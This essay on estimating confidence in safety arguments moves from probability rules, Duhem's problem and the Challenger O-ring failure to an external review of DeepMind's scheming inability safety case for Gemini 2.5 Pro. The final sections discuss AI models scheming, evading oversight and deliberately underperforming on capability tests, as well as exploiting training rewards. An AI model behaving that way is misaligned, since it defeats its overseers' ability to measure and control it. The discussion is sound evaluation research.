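The product method multiplies the confidences, assuming that the supporting claims are independent. If a claim needs two supporting claims and we are 90% confident in each, we get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts, here 10% and 10%, and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives 80%. It doesn't need to assume independence, because the probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each is false. If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the method gives a confidence of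 zero.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a published argument about cyberattacks. This part claims that if an AI system makes a new type of attack possible, the developer will detect this and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects every new attack within a day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the system goes offline within a day after that. Each of the three needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is suitable, and the step from them to the main claim also needs a side-claim, which makes seven components. With illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%, the product method gave about 20% confidence in the main claim, and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

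They then asked how good the components would have to be for 95% confidence in this part of the argument. If all seven have the same confidence *p*:

Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 99.29%

Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve for AI, and a complete safety case has far more than seven components. With 50 components, the product method would require about 99.9% confidence in each.

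These figures are easy to misread. Both methods give the probability that every component is true, and a system may be safe even if one of them is false. The attack might be harmless, or the developer might take nine days and still be in time. So 20% confidence in the argument does not mean an 80% chance of disaster. To estimate the risk, we also need to know how dangerous the system would be if the argument were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this, which is the law of total probability again:

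Risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the boiler engineer is 95% confident in her argument. If it is right, the boiler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting within five years, and if it is wrong, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that her argument is wrong. She would gain very little by improving a design that is already good enough if the argument is right.

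The two methods also penalise thoroughness. Each claim that an author adds brings some doubt with it, so a careful argument with many small steps scores lower than a careless one with a few big ones. Largely for reasons like this, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. They now choose a rule according to how the supporting claims relate to each other. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the rules give very different answers:

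| How the supporting claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and they may depend on each other in any way | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |
| They remove the same doubts | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
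| Each removes doubts about the same claim, independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule is also a background belief, and here it matters more than any of the three confidences. The last rule calls for caution, because multiplying the doubts gave too optimistic an answer in Littlewood and Wright's examples.

The better choice of rule doesn't help with the cyberattack argument. Staff can respond to an attack only after someone has detected it, so each of the three claims builds on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the probabilities already account for this dependence. For example, the 81% for updating the safety case is the probability that staff update it once they know about an attack. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore exactly right, and gives about a 22% probability that all three claims hold. If that seems too low, the developer has to improve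 the monitoring or find better evidence for it.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

Two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby, who disagree with Graydon and Holloway about the value of such calculations, say the pair showed that all 12 methods can produce implausible results.

In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, an argument has many supporting claims, all but one of them strong. Most methods give the argument a high score, even if the weak claim is about something that could cause an accident. In another, two claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the author splits the strong claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything about the system. In a third, the argument is that a system is safe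 because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the method they were examining still gave 86.4% confidence in safety, down from 90.0%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should check an argument's logic before calculating anything. Nobody would accept a claim with 0.01% confidence as true, so the argument would fail that check and no calculation would follow. They also consider the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole.

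The reply deals with the extreme cases but is less convincing for moderate ones. Suppose reviewers accept 20 claims as true, 19 of them with 99% confidence and one with 70%. If the claims cover equal shares of the risk, the average is nearly 98%, and someone who sees only the average will not notice the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that looking at probabilities helps to find claims like this, but it helps only if the reader looks at the separate probabilities.

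Their own method can also go wrong. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. But they are only 90% confident that the two methods are different enough to be independent, so they multiply by 0.9 and arrive at 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the analysis found nothing wrong. The mistake is that multiplying by 0.9 treats the claim as false whenever the two methods are not independent. Even if they overlapped completely, testing would still justify 95%, so the law of total probability gives at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

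A more basic objection is that nobody knows where the starting probabilities come from. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20, but safety cases about advanced AI have no long record that anyone can check, as forecasters do. To make the estimates depend less on individuals, Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of the experts in a structured estimation process. Other people could then reproduce the figures, though the figures could still be wrong.

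Refusing to use numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which failed partly because people disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

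It seems reasonable to trust conclusions that still hold when the numbers change. The 9.3% in the AI model example depends on the developer's initial 30%, which may be little more than a guess. Had the developer started from 10%, one pass would have left 2.6%. But with 80% confidence in the test, more passes will lower the probability very little from either starting point, and knowing this is enough to decide what to do next.

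### Measuring the strength of the evidence

A high probability of safety after a test does not show that the test provided much evidence. Suppose the developer was already 99% confident that the model was harmless, then gave it a test that every model passes. The developer would still be 99% confident afterwards and could truthfully report this figure, even though the test contributed nothing to it.

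For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by a confirmation measure, which shows how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. They want this measure to reach some threshold before anyone relies on the evidence. One measure, proposed by I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is zero when the ratio is 1 and positive when the ratio is above 1.

In the AI example, the claim is that the model lacks the capability. If the test is certain to work, a pass is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. With 80% confidence that the test works, that ratio falls to about 4.2, and repeated passes cannot raise it above 5. The initial 30% does not affect any of these ratios.

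Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about software testing, using probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air". Software that passes its tests has a 99.5% probability of being correct, but their figures imply that the probability was already 98.5% before testing. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. The ratio is low mainly because the oracle is poor. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test, which improves the oracle, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio then rises to about 7.5, while the probability that the software is correct rises only from 99.5% to 99.85%. Someone who looked only at that probability might conclude that improving the oracle was not worth the trouble.

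A developer who uses a confirmation measure still needs background beliefs, because estimating how often a dangerous model would pass requires estimating how likely the test is to work. Anyone making a decision also needs the final probability. If a model is 90% likely to have a dangerous capability before the test, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 20 is strong evidence, but it still leaves a 31% chance that the model is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use both, first checking that the evidence is strong enough to rely on and then estimating how probable the claim is given that evidence.

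## Deciding what to give up when a result goes against the argument

Most of the calculations so far have concerned tests that a system passed. Suppose the boiler engineer now borrows a hot chamber and heats it to 55 °C, and the valve stays open on the 38th signal. The relay may have stuck. But the rig may have failed to send the signal, the valve may have jammed for some unrelated reason, or the chamber's thermometer may be wrong and the air inside far hotter than in any boiler house. The open valve shows that something she believed is false, and she has to decide which belief to give up.

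### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem, the French physicist whose view Hempel came to share, described this difficulty in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis H usually implies a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the conditions of the experiment. A failed prediction then supports this argument:

1. If H and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the prediction is true.
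2. The prediction is false.
3. Therefore, H or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show where the error is. Duhem adds, in a passage Mayo (1996) quotes in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, that a physicist who blames the hypothesis implicitly accepts everything else he used to make the prediction, so his conclusion is only as justified as his confidence in all of it.

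The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point about physics to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics, although he later said that someone who revises logic is only changing the subject. On his view, people can keep almost any belief if they are willing to change enough of the others. In a passage reprinted in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), Quine describes how a scientist might choose which belief to give up. The scientist drops whichever one seems most suspect or matters least to the overall theory, then looks for other beliefs that imply it, because some of those have to go too.

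Blaming the thermometer can force the engineer to give up other beliefs too. If a laboratory had certified it, she can no longer believe that everything the laboratory certifies is accurate, and her other instruments may have come from the same laboratory. Quine's advice to drop what matters least also needs care in a safety argument, because a manufacturer with a delivery date may prefer to give up any belief other than the safety claim.

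Longino notes that Duhem's assumptions differ in character from her background beliefs, but doesn't explain how. One difference is that Duhem's assumptions are needed to get from a hypothesis to a prediction, while Longino's beliefs are needed to get from an observation to a hypothesis. For example, the engineer had to assume that the rig sent proper signals to predict that a good controller would pass in the cool workshop. She didn't need a belief about heat to predict this, but she did need one to treat the passes as evidence about the boiler house. So if the controller had failed in the workshop, she could have blamed the rig's signals, but not the relay's behaviour at 55 °C. Some beliefs play both roles, but the distinction helps the engineer list what could have caused a particular failure.

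### Dorling's calculation

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used probability theory to explain why scientists often blame an auxiliary assumption and keep their theory. His example was an apparent acceleration in the moon's motion. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for it, but the astronomer John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling supposed that they had started with a probability of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption. On his figures, the mismatch lowered the probability of the theory only to 0.898, but lowered that of the assumption to 0.003.

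In a 1989 book, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method to an example from chemistry, which *The Duhem Problem* (2018) recounts. In 1815 William Prout suggested that hydrogen was the building block of the other elements, so their atomic weights should all be multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine should have weighed 36, but chemists measured 35.83. Prout and his ally Thomson attributed the difference to experimental error.

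Let T be Prout's hypothesis and A the assumption that the measurements were accurate enough to test it. Howson and Urbach also started from 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, and treated the two as independent. If both are true, chemists could not have measured 35.83. Howson and Urbach's results follow if this value is twice as probable when only T is true as it is when T is false, say 2% against 1%:

| | Probability before | Probability of measuring 35.83 | Product |
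|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| T false, A true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| T false, A false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082, so Bayes' theorem gives:

P(T | 35.83) = 0.0072 / 0.0082 ≈ 0.88

P(A | 35.83) = 0.0006 / 0.0082 ≈ 0.07

The measurement eliminates the first row, which had more than half the probability. Most of the remaining probability is in the second row, where Prout is right and the measurements are poor. So chemists with these beliefs could reasonably keep the hypothesis and distrust their measurements.

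They would also have been mistaken. Chlorine is a mixture of atoms about 35 and 37 times as heavy as hydrogen, so its average weight is not a whole number no matter how carefully anyone measures it. *The Duhem Problem* adds that chemists on the Continent had doubted Prout all along. A chemist who used the same likelihoods but began with a probability of only 0.2 for T would have ended with 0.17 for T and 0.50 for A, and would have had no strong reason to distrust the measurements.

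### What the answer depends on

The likelihoods matter even more than the starting probabilities. Suppose chemists had known of a rival theory that predicted a weight of about 35.83, so that an accurate measurement had a 20% chance of giving this value if Prout was wrong. The third product becomes 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012. The probability of T then falls from 0.9 to 0.37, while the probability of A rises slightly from 0.6 to 0.61, so the blame now falls on the hypothesis instead of the measurements.

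Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reached a similar view of his own example. He had estimated that theories able to produce the moon's acceleration made up only about 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to Newton's rivals, and he found that this estimate protected Newton's theory. Even if an astronomer began with a probability of only 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption about friction, the theory would fall only to 0.56, while the assumption would fall to 0.07. So the less probable belief does not always lose more probability. Dorling thought that theories in the social sciences usually lack this protection, because a plausible rival that predicts the awkward result is easy to find.

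Safety claims usually have a rival that predicts the failed test. The rival to "This controller is safe" is "This controller is unsafe", and we expect unsafe controllers to fail tests. Suppose the engineer was 90% confident in her controller and 95% confident in the rig before the valve stayed open. Suppose also that a good controller on a good rig never fails, and that a failure is equally likely whether the controller, the rig or both are faulty. She trusted the rig more than the controller, so although she was highly confident in both, her confidence in the controller should fall to 31%. Scientists were right to stand by Newton, but their case is therefore a poor comparison for an engineer defending a safety claim after a failed test.

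Mayo objects more generally that such calculations reconstruct a decision without justifying it. If we swapped the numbers assigned to the theory and the auxiliary assumption, the same arithmetic would lead us to blame the theory. Scientists challenged about an anomaly do not defend themselves by reporting their degrees of belief, and if they did, someone would tell them to get evidence.

Mayo also distinguishes having evidence that an assumption is to blame from being unable to rule it out. In the moon example, the anomaly alone showed at most that tidal friction might be responsible. Dorling, with his figure of 0.003, treats the matter as nearly settled, but Mayo would blame neither the theory nor the assumption until one of them had been through a severe test. A severe test is roughly one that would very probably have exposed the error if there was one.

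Mayo seems right that the arithmetic can't replace an investigation, though judging whether a test is severe also takes background beliefs. An engineer can still use the calculation to see what she would have to believe to keep her claim. Leaving the question open has a practical consequence for her that it didn't have for astronomers, because if she can't tell whether the relay or the rig was at fault, she doesn't have a test showing that the controller works in heat, and the factory shouldn't install it on the basis of this test.

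### Rules for a safety argument

To make this decision easier, the engineer should write down before the test which results would count against her claim and what she will do if she gets one. She might write, "If the valve stays open after any of 200 signals at 55 °C, I will withdraw the claim until we know why." Without such a statement, she may come to see a single failure in 200 as a good score. She should also list the beliefs her prediction depends on and check as many as she can in advance.

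Researchers in some fields already do part of this through preregistration, recording their predictions and methods before they collect data. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* argues that they should also consider their auxiliary assumptions. Particle physicists go further and test theirs. According to *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), which examines the discovery of the Higgs boson, they had tested some extensively before the Large Hadron Collider was built, and could test others during the experiments because the collider's experiments overlap. When a result surprised them, they already had reasons to trust or distrust particular assumptions.

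If she blames a background belief after a failure, she should have evidence against it other than the failure itself. Suppose she says the rig must have missed a signal. The rig's log might show a gap at the 38th signal, or a technician might find a loose cable. If she finds nothing, her explanation is ad hoc, meaning that its only support is the result it explains away. *When Rituals Fail* gives the example of a rainmaking ritual that brings no rain. Believers may say that somebody in the community broke a taboo, and they can say this after every dry week. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that whole research programmes can decline in this way, with auxiliary assumptions serving only to protect the core theory from the data.

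Probability theory gives a reason to distrust explanations like "something interfered." *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as one package and judges it by how probable it made the result. A package that includes "unless something interfered" fits nearly any result, so it can't have made the actual one very probable. A loose cable is a better explanation because it implies other things that could have turned out to be false, such as that entries are missing from the log.

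Sometimes a background belief is wrong. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* concerns Lucia de B., a Dutch nurse who was on duty during a suspicious number of medical incidents. A statistician calculated that this was extremely unlikely to happen by chance alone. But his calculation relied on assumptions about the shifts, and the chance of an incident may vary greatly between shifts regardless of who is on duty. Without independent support for those assumptions, the improbable result could just as well have shown that they were wrong. Dutch courts convicted her and acquitted her years later.

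Even a justified excuse only means that the test doesn't count. If the engineer proves that the rig was faulty, her confidence returns to 90%, and she has to repeat the test.

The engineer should check welcome results just as carefully. Astronomers regarded Laplace's calculation as a triumph for Newton until someone noticed a mistake in it. On Dorling's figures, the mistaken calculation would have raised the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.996. An engineer who opens up the rig only after a failure will find the faults that cause false failures, but she may never find a fault that causes false passes, which is the kind that could kill someone. She could decide in advance to inspect the rig after every series of tests, whatever the result.

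### The *Challenger* launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident traced it to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each such joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping, but the rings sealed poorly when they were cold.

The design did not allow for hot gas damaging the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one, and they later found damage on other flights. A prediction had failed, so NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had to give something up. They kept the claim that the joint was safe and gave up the belief that a safe joint would show no erosion.

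They did have some evidence for this choice. On a flight in January 1985, erosion had reached about a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In an experiment, engineers had to cut a ring to a depth of a full radius before it failed. Officials concluded they had a safety factor of three.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised this reasoning in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), by comparing the joint to a bridge. Engineers may give a bridge a safety factor of three by building it to carry three times its expected load. But if an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam should not have cracked. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight,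 so nobody could be confident that it wouldn't be three times as deep next time.

The cutting experiment gave independent evidence only of how much damage a ring could survive. The argument also needed the belief that gas would never do more damage than that, and the only support for this belief was that it had not happened yet. A limit on erosion set before the first flight would presumably have been zero.

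On the evening before the launch, forecasters predicted unusual cold. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest flight so far, in January 1985. NASA managers objected that O-rings had also suffered damage on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so the link with temperature was unclear. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove that a launch was safe.

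The commission found that the managers had compared only the flights with damage. There had been 24 earlier flights, and engineers had recovered the boosters from 23 of them:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F (12–17 °C) | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F (19–27 °C) | 3 | 16 |

Someone who looks only at the flights with damage sees four cool ones and three warm ones, with no obvious pattern. Including the flights without damage shows that all four cool flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage.

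An engineer who leaves out the undamaged flights is assuming that they provide no evidence about what goes wrong. To find out whether cold made damage more likely, she needs to know how often damage occurred at each temperature, so she has to count every flight. Leaving some out may seem natural when she is studying damage, and it would be reasonable if the question were what the damage looked like.

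Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the records of all 23 flights to estimate what people could have predicted before the launch. They fitted a logistic regression, in which the odds of damage change by a constant factor with each degree of temperature, and then estimated how likely the damage was to lead to a catastrophic joint failure. They put the probability of such a failure at 13% or more at 31°F (−1 °C), the launch temperature. If the launch had waited until the temperature reached 60°F (16 °C), they estimated that the probability would have been lower, at 2% or more.

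The 13% depends on the background belief that the trend between 53°F and 81°F continues down to 31°F. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the data can't confirm this, and a different model could give a very different figure. But managers who wanted to launch also had to assume that the O-rings would seal well enough at 31°F, and the flight records gave them less reason to assume that. They didn't need an exact probability to see that waiting for a warmer day was safer.

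But waiting would not have made the joint safe. A 2% chance of catastrophe is 1 in 50 for each launch, whereas Feynman reported that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. By 1986 the flights had given NASA reason to doubt the joint in any weather.

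## A worked review of tests meant to show that an AI model could not cause severe harm

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm because it had done poorly on a set of tests. In April 2026 outside reviewers published a critique in which they found that the argument depended on background beliefs with little support, though DeepMind had raised many of the same doubts itself.

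### The argument

Google DeepMind made an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. Here the harm would come from scheming, which Google DeepMind defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives (aims the developers did not intend). An inability argument is attractive because nobody has to establish what a model's aims are, since a model with bad aims is still safe if it can't act on them.

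The argument, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, has this form:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

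Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it is running in. DeepMind measured them with sixteen practical exercises, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. The argument is deductively valid, so the review needs to check whether its premises are true. Premise 2 comes from the test results, but concluding that the model lacks the capability because it failed these exercises requires several further beliefs.

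The claim was also vague about the system, the use, the harm and the period. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini with the tools and memory it would have in practice. DeepMind described the use as "internal deployment", which might mean within its own laboratory or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but didn't specify any measurable sign that would show it no longer held.

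The wording of the claim also varied. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract uses "almost certainly incapable", and the text usually restricts the claim to harm through scheming. Taken literally, the diagram's version includes harm without scheming, which the argument doesn't cover. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the rest of it.

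### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield devised with Rushby. Some of the faults they list are departures from its rules, which will matter less to readers who don't use it. DeepMind clarified the intended claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

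Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the scope and the logic, and drew up its own model of the deployed system and its own account of how harm might arise. Two people each took one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the argument.

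The first reading was surprisingly productive. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that the team's initial notes, at least when pooled, already contained many of the problems they later developed, and that people with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance found more problems. When they returned to the notes at the end, they also found significant doubts that the structured stage had not addressed. One was that the argument treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model may have it in part. So an unsystematic reading is still useful alongside a systematic procedure, and it seems wise to keep the notes.

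### Four background beliefs

The reviewers recorded their doubts against individual parts of DeepMind's diagram. Most of them concern one of four beliefs:

| Background belief | DeepMind's support | What the reviewers found | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires both capabilities | Published work on scheming, and an analogy with the oversight of employees | The sources don't establish the required levels, and people under ordinary oversight have caused great harm | Argue that the model lacks both capabilities, and justify the levels for a specified system |
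| The exercises stand in for real conditions | The design of the exercises | They cover part of each capability, and many of them overlap | Add more varied exercises, or argue that failure on these carries over |
| The model showed its full ability | Its results, and those of a few people for comparison | Nothing rules out deliberate underperformance, so the results show only a minimum | Report what the testers did to bring out hidden ability |
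| The result carries over to the deployed system | Tests mainly of the model by itself | Tools, memory and instructions can add to what the model can do | Test the whole deployed system, or limit the claim to what was tested |

Stronger evidence for one of these beliefs may not support the others. Even if the exercises were perfectly realistic, for example, the third belief would still be in doubt, because a model can underperform on a realistic exercise as easily as on an artificial one.

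### Whether severe harm requires both capabilities

DeepMind claimed that experts agree situational awareness is needed, and cited a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers read both and found that Cotra's report supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, though Cotra doesn't say how much. Ngo and colleagues also discuss failures that need no awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its trainers reward it. This counts against the broad claim in the diagram, but not against the narrower claim about scheming.

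DeepMind based the level of stealth on an analogy with employees. It reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI model under comparable oversight would need the same skill to do either. The diagram labels the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling in the paper. The analogy also needs evidence that oversight of employees has worked, that AI models will get at least as much of it, and that they resemble employees in the ways that matter. DeepMind itself had pointed out that a model may work much faster than a person and produce more than people can review.

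The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers attributed the harm in both cases to access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls, and nobody at either company had to hide anything to cause it.

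Of the two examples, only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that, whereas an analysis the reviewers cite put the possible cost of the CrowdStrike incident to the British economy at up to £2.3 billion. Both were accidents, and they are weak evidence of how often someone who set out to do harm would succeed, because companies make enormous numbers of changes and very few end this way. But DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, and one case is enough to refute that. If a harmful change can get through when nobody is trying to hide it, top human-level skill at hiding can't be a strict requirement for causing severe harm.

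The reviewers also argued that one capability might be enough, since a model might not need to discover details of its setting if its instructions already contained them. They therefore recommended arguing that the model lacks both capabilities, which is a much harder claim for DeepMind to support. Suppose DeepMind were 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that these doubts were independent. It could then be 96% confident that the model lacks at least one of them, but only 64% confident that it lacks both. Even the 96% is too high if a single fault, such as the model holding back on every test, could spoil both sets of tests, as in Littlewood and Wright's examples.

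### From failed exercises to a missing capability

DeepMind cited its results as evidence for its claims without explaining why the results supported them. For example, it offered the exercises themselves as evidence that they reflect the stealth needed in practice. It could have argued that each exercise is no harder than the real task and requires no unrelated skill that the model might lack. A reviewer could then have checked both statements.

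Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues doubt the second one, because a model could fail the situational awareness exercises by giving up too soon or using its tools badly. The safety argument could still hold if such a model is unlikely to cause much harm, but it would then depend on the model's lack of persistence or skill with tools, which the argument doesn't mention and developers are working hard to overcome. The reviewers make a similar point about situational awareness. It makes a model more useful to customers, so the developer has commercial reasons to build up the capability whose absence is supposed to make the model safe.

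The number of exercises also overstates the evidence. Nine of the eleven situational awareness exercises were variations on one pattern, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with the capability has an even chance of failing each test, while a model without it always fails. Failing eleven independent tests would then be 2,048 times as likely for a model without the capability as for a model with it, but failing three would be only eight times as likely.

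The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth exercises meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. The comparison with human performance was also rough, because DeepMind had tested very few people. DeepMind itself said that the human results "should be taken with a pinch of salt".

Google's tests of hacking skill show how much a model's score can depend on the choice of tasks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of the 13 in a newer set, which simulate complete attacks instead of single steps. Google concluded that the model was still below its critical level for cyberattacks. Someone who saw only one set of results might think the model was close to that level or far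 below it, depending on the set. Google has a good reason to prefer the more realistic set, but a score of zero doesn't show how close the model came to solving the challenges.

### What the tests did support

The reviewers judged each piece of evidence by the same comparison as a likelihood ratio, but they gave their answers in words. They thought that numbers would be too subjective, that the results overlapped too much to combine, and that the real disagreement was about what the exercises measured. On a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, they reached these verdicts:

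| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The exercises stand in for the capability | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model does poorly on the exercises | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the capability that matters in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

So the tests moderately support the narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro performed on them, but only weakly support the claims about deployment, on which its safety depends. The two reviewers said the work made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the verdicts themselves were "not directly useful". That seems too modest, since the table shows that better evidence would help most in the rows above and below the middle one. More runs of the same exercises would strengthen the middle row instead.

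The reviewers also argue that tests of a model's behaviour could not justify such a claim on their own, however well designed. They say that for systems able to cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Testing alone can't do this in practice, because it would take about three billion trials without a failure to show it with 95% confidence. The standard may be too strict for a laboratory's internal tool, but DeepMind had not stated a target that the reviewers could use instead.

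### Whether the review was fair

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and say DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them. For instance, DeepMind had said that the exercises might be too hard or too specific, that the model might underperform deliberately, and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument and DeepMind's decision to release the tests for others to use.

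But DeepMind did not resolve these doubts, and said the argument would still hold for the near future. The reviewers assume DeepMind regarded the doubts as residual. They object that it neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Listing a doubt is better than leaving it out, but readers can't tell from the list alone whether a doubt is minor or fatal to the argument.

It is also unclear whether the safety case was meant to justify deployment or was a piece of research. The published information for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests that it played some part in the decision to release the model. But in September 2025 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, described its levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The reviewers could not tell what the safety case was for, and they applied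 the standards for deployment.

Some of their criticisms are fair only on that reading. For example, they object that DeepMind provided no log of hazards and no classification of how critical the system was, which few people would expect in a research paper. They acknowledge that these gaps reflect the state of the field. Their criticisms of the evidence don't depend on what the results are used for. For instance, nine similar exercises provide less evidence than nine different ones.

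### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full capability in a test. Much of it is building a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and organises its work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, collect results showing how much a scaffold can matter. In one experiment, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. In another, 13.6% of OpenAI o1-preview's solutions to machine-learning competitions beat the median human, and a better scaffold raised that share to 59.1%.

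These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may gain less from scaffolding, because developers now train them to do some of this planning and reasoning without help. But someone who had tested o1-preview with the weaker scaffold would have badly underestimated it. A model's failure is therefore weak evidence that it can't do a task unless the testers report how hard they tried to get it to succeed.

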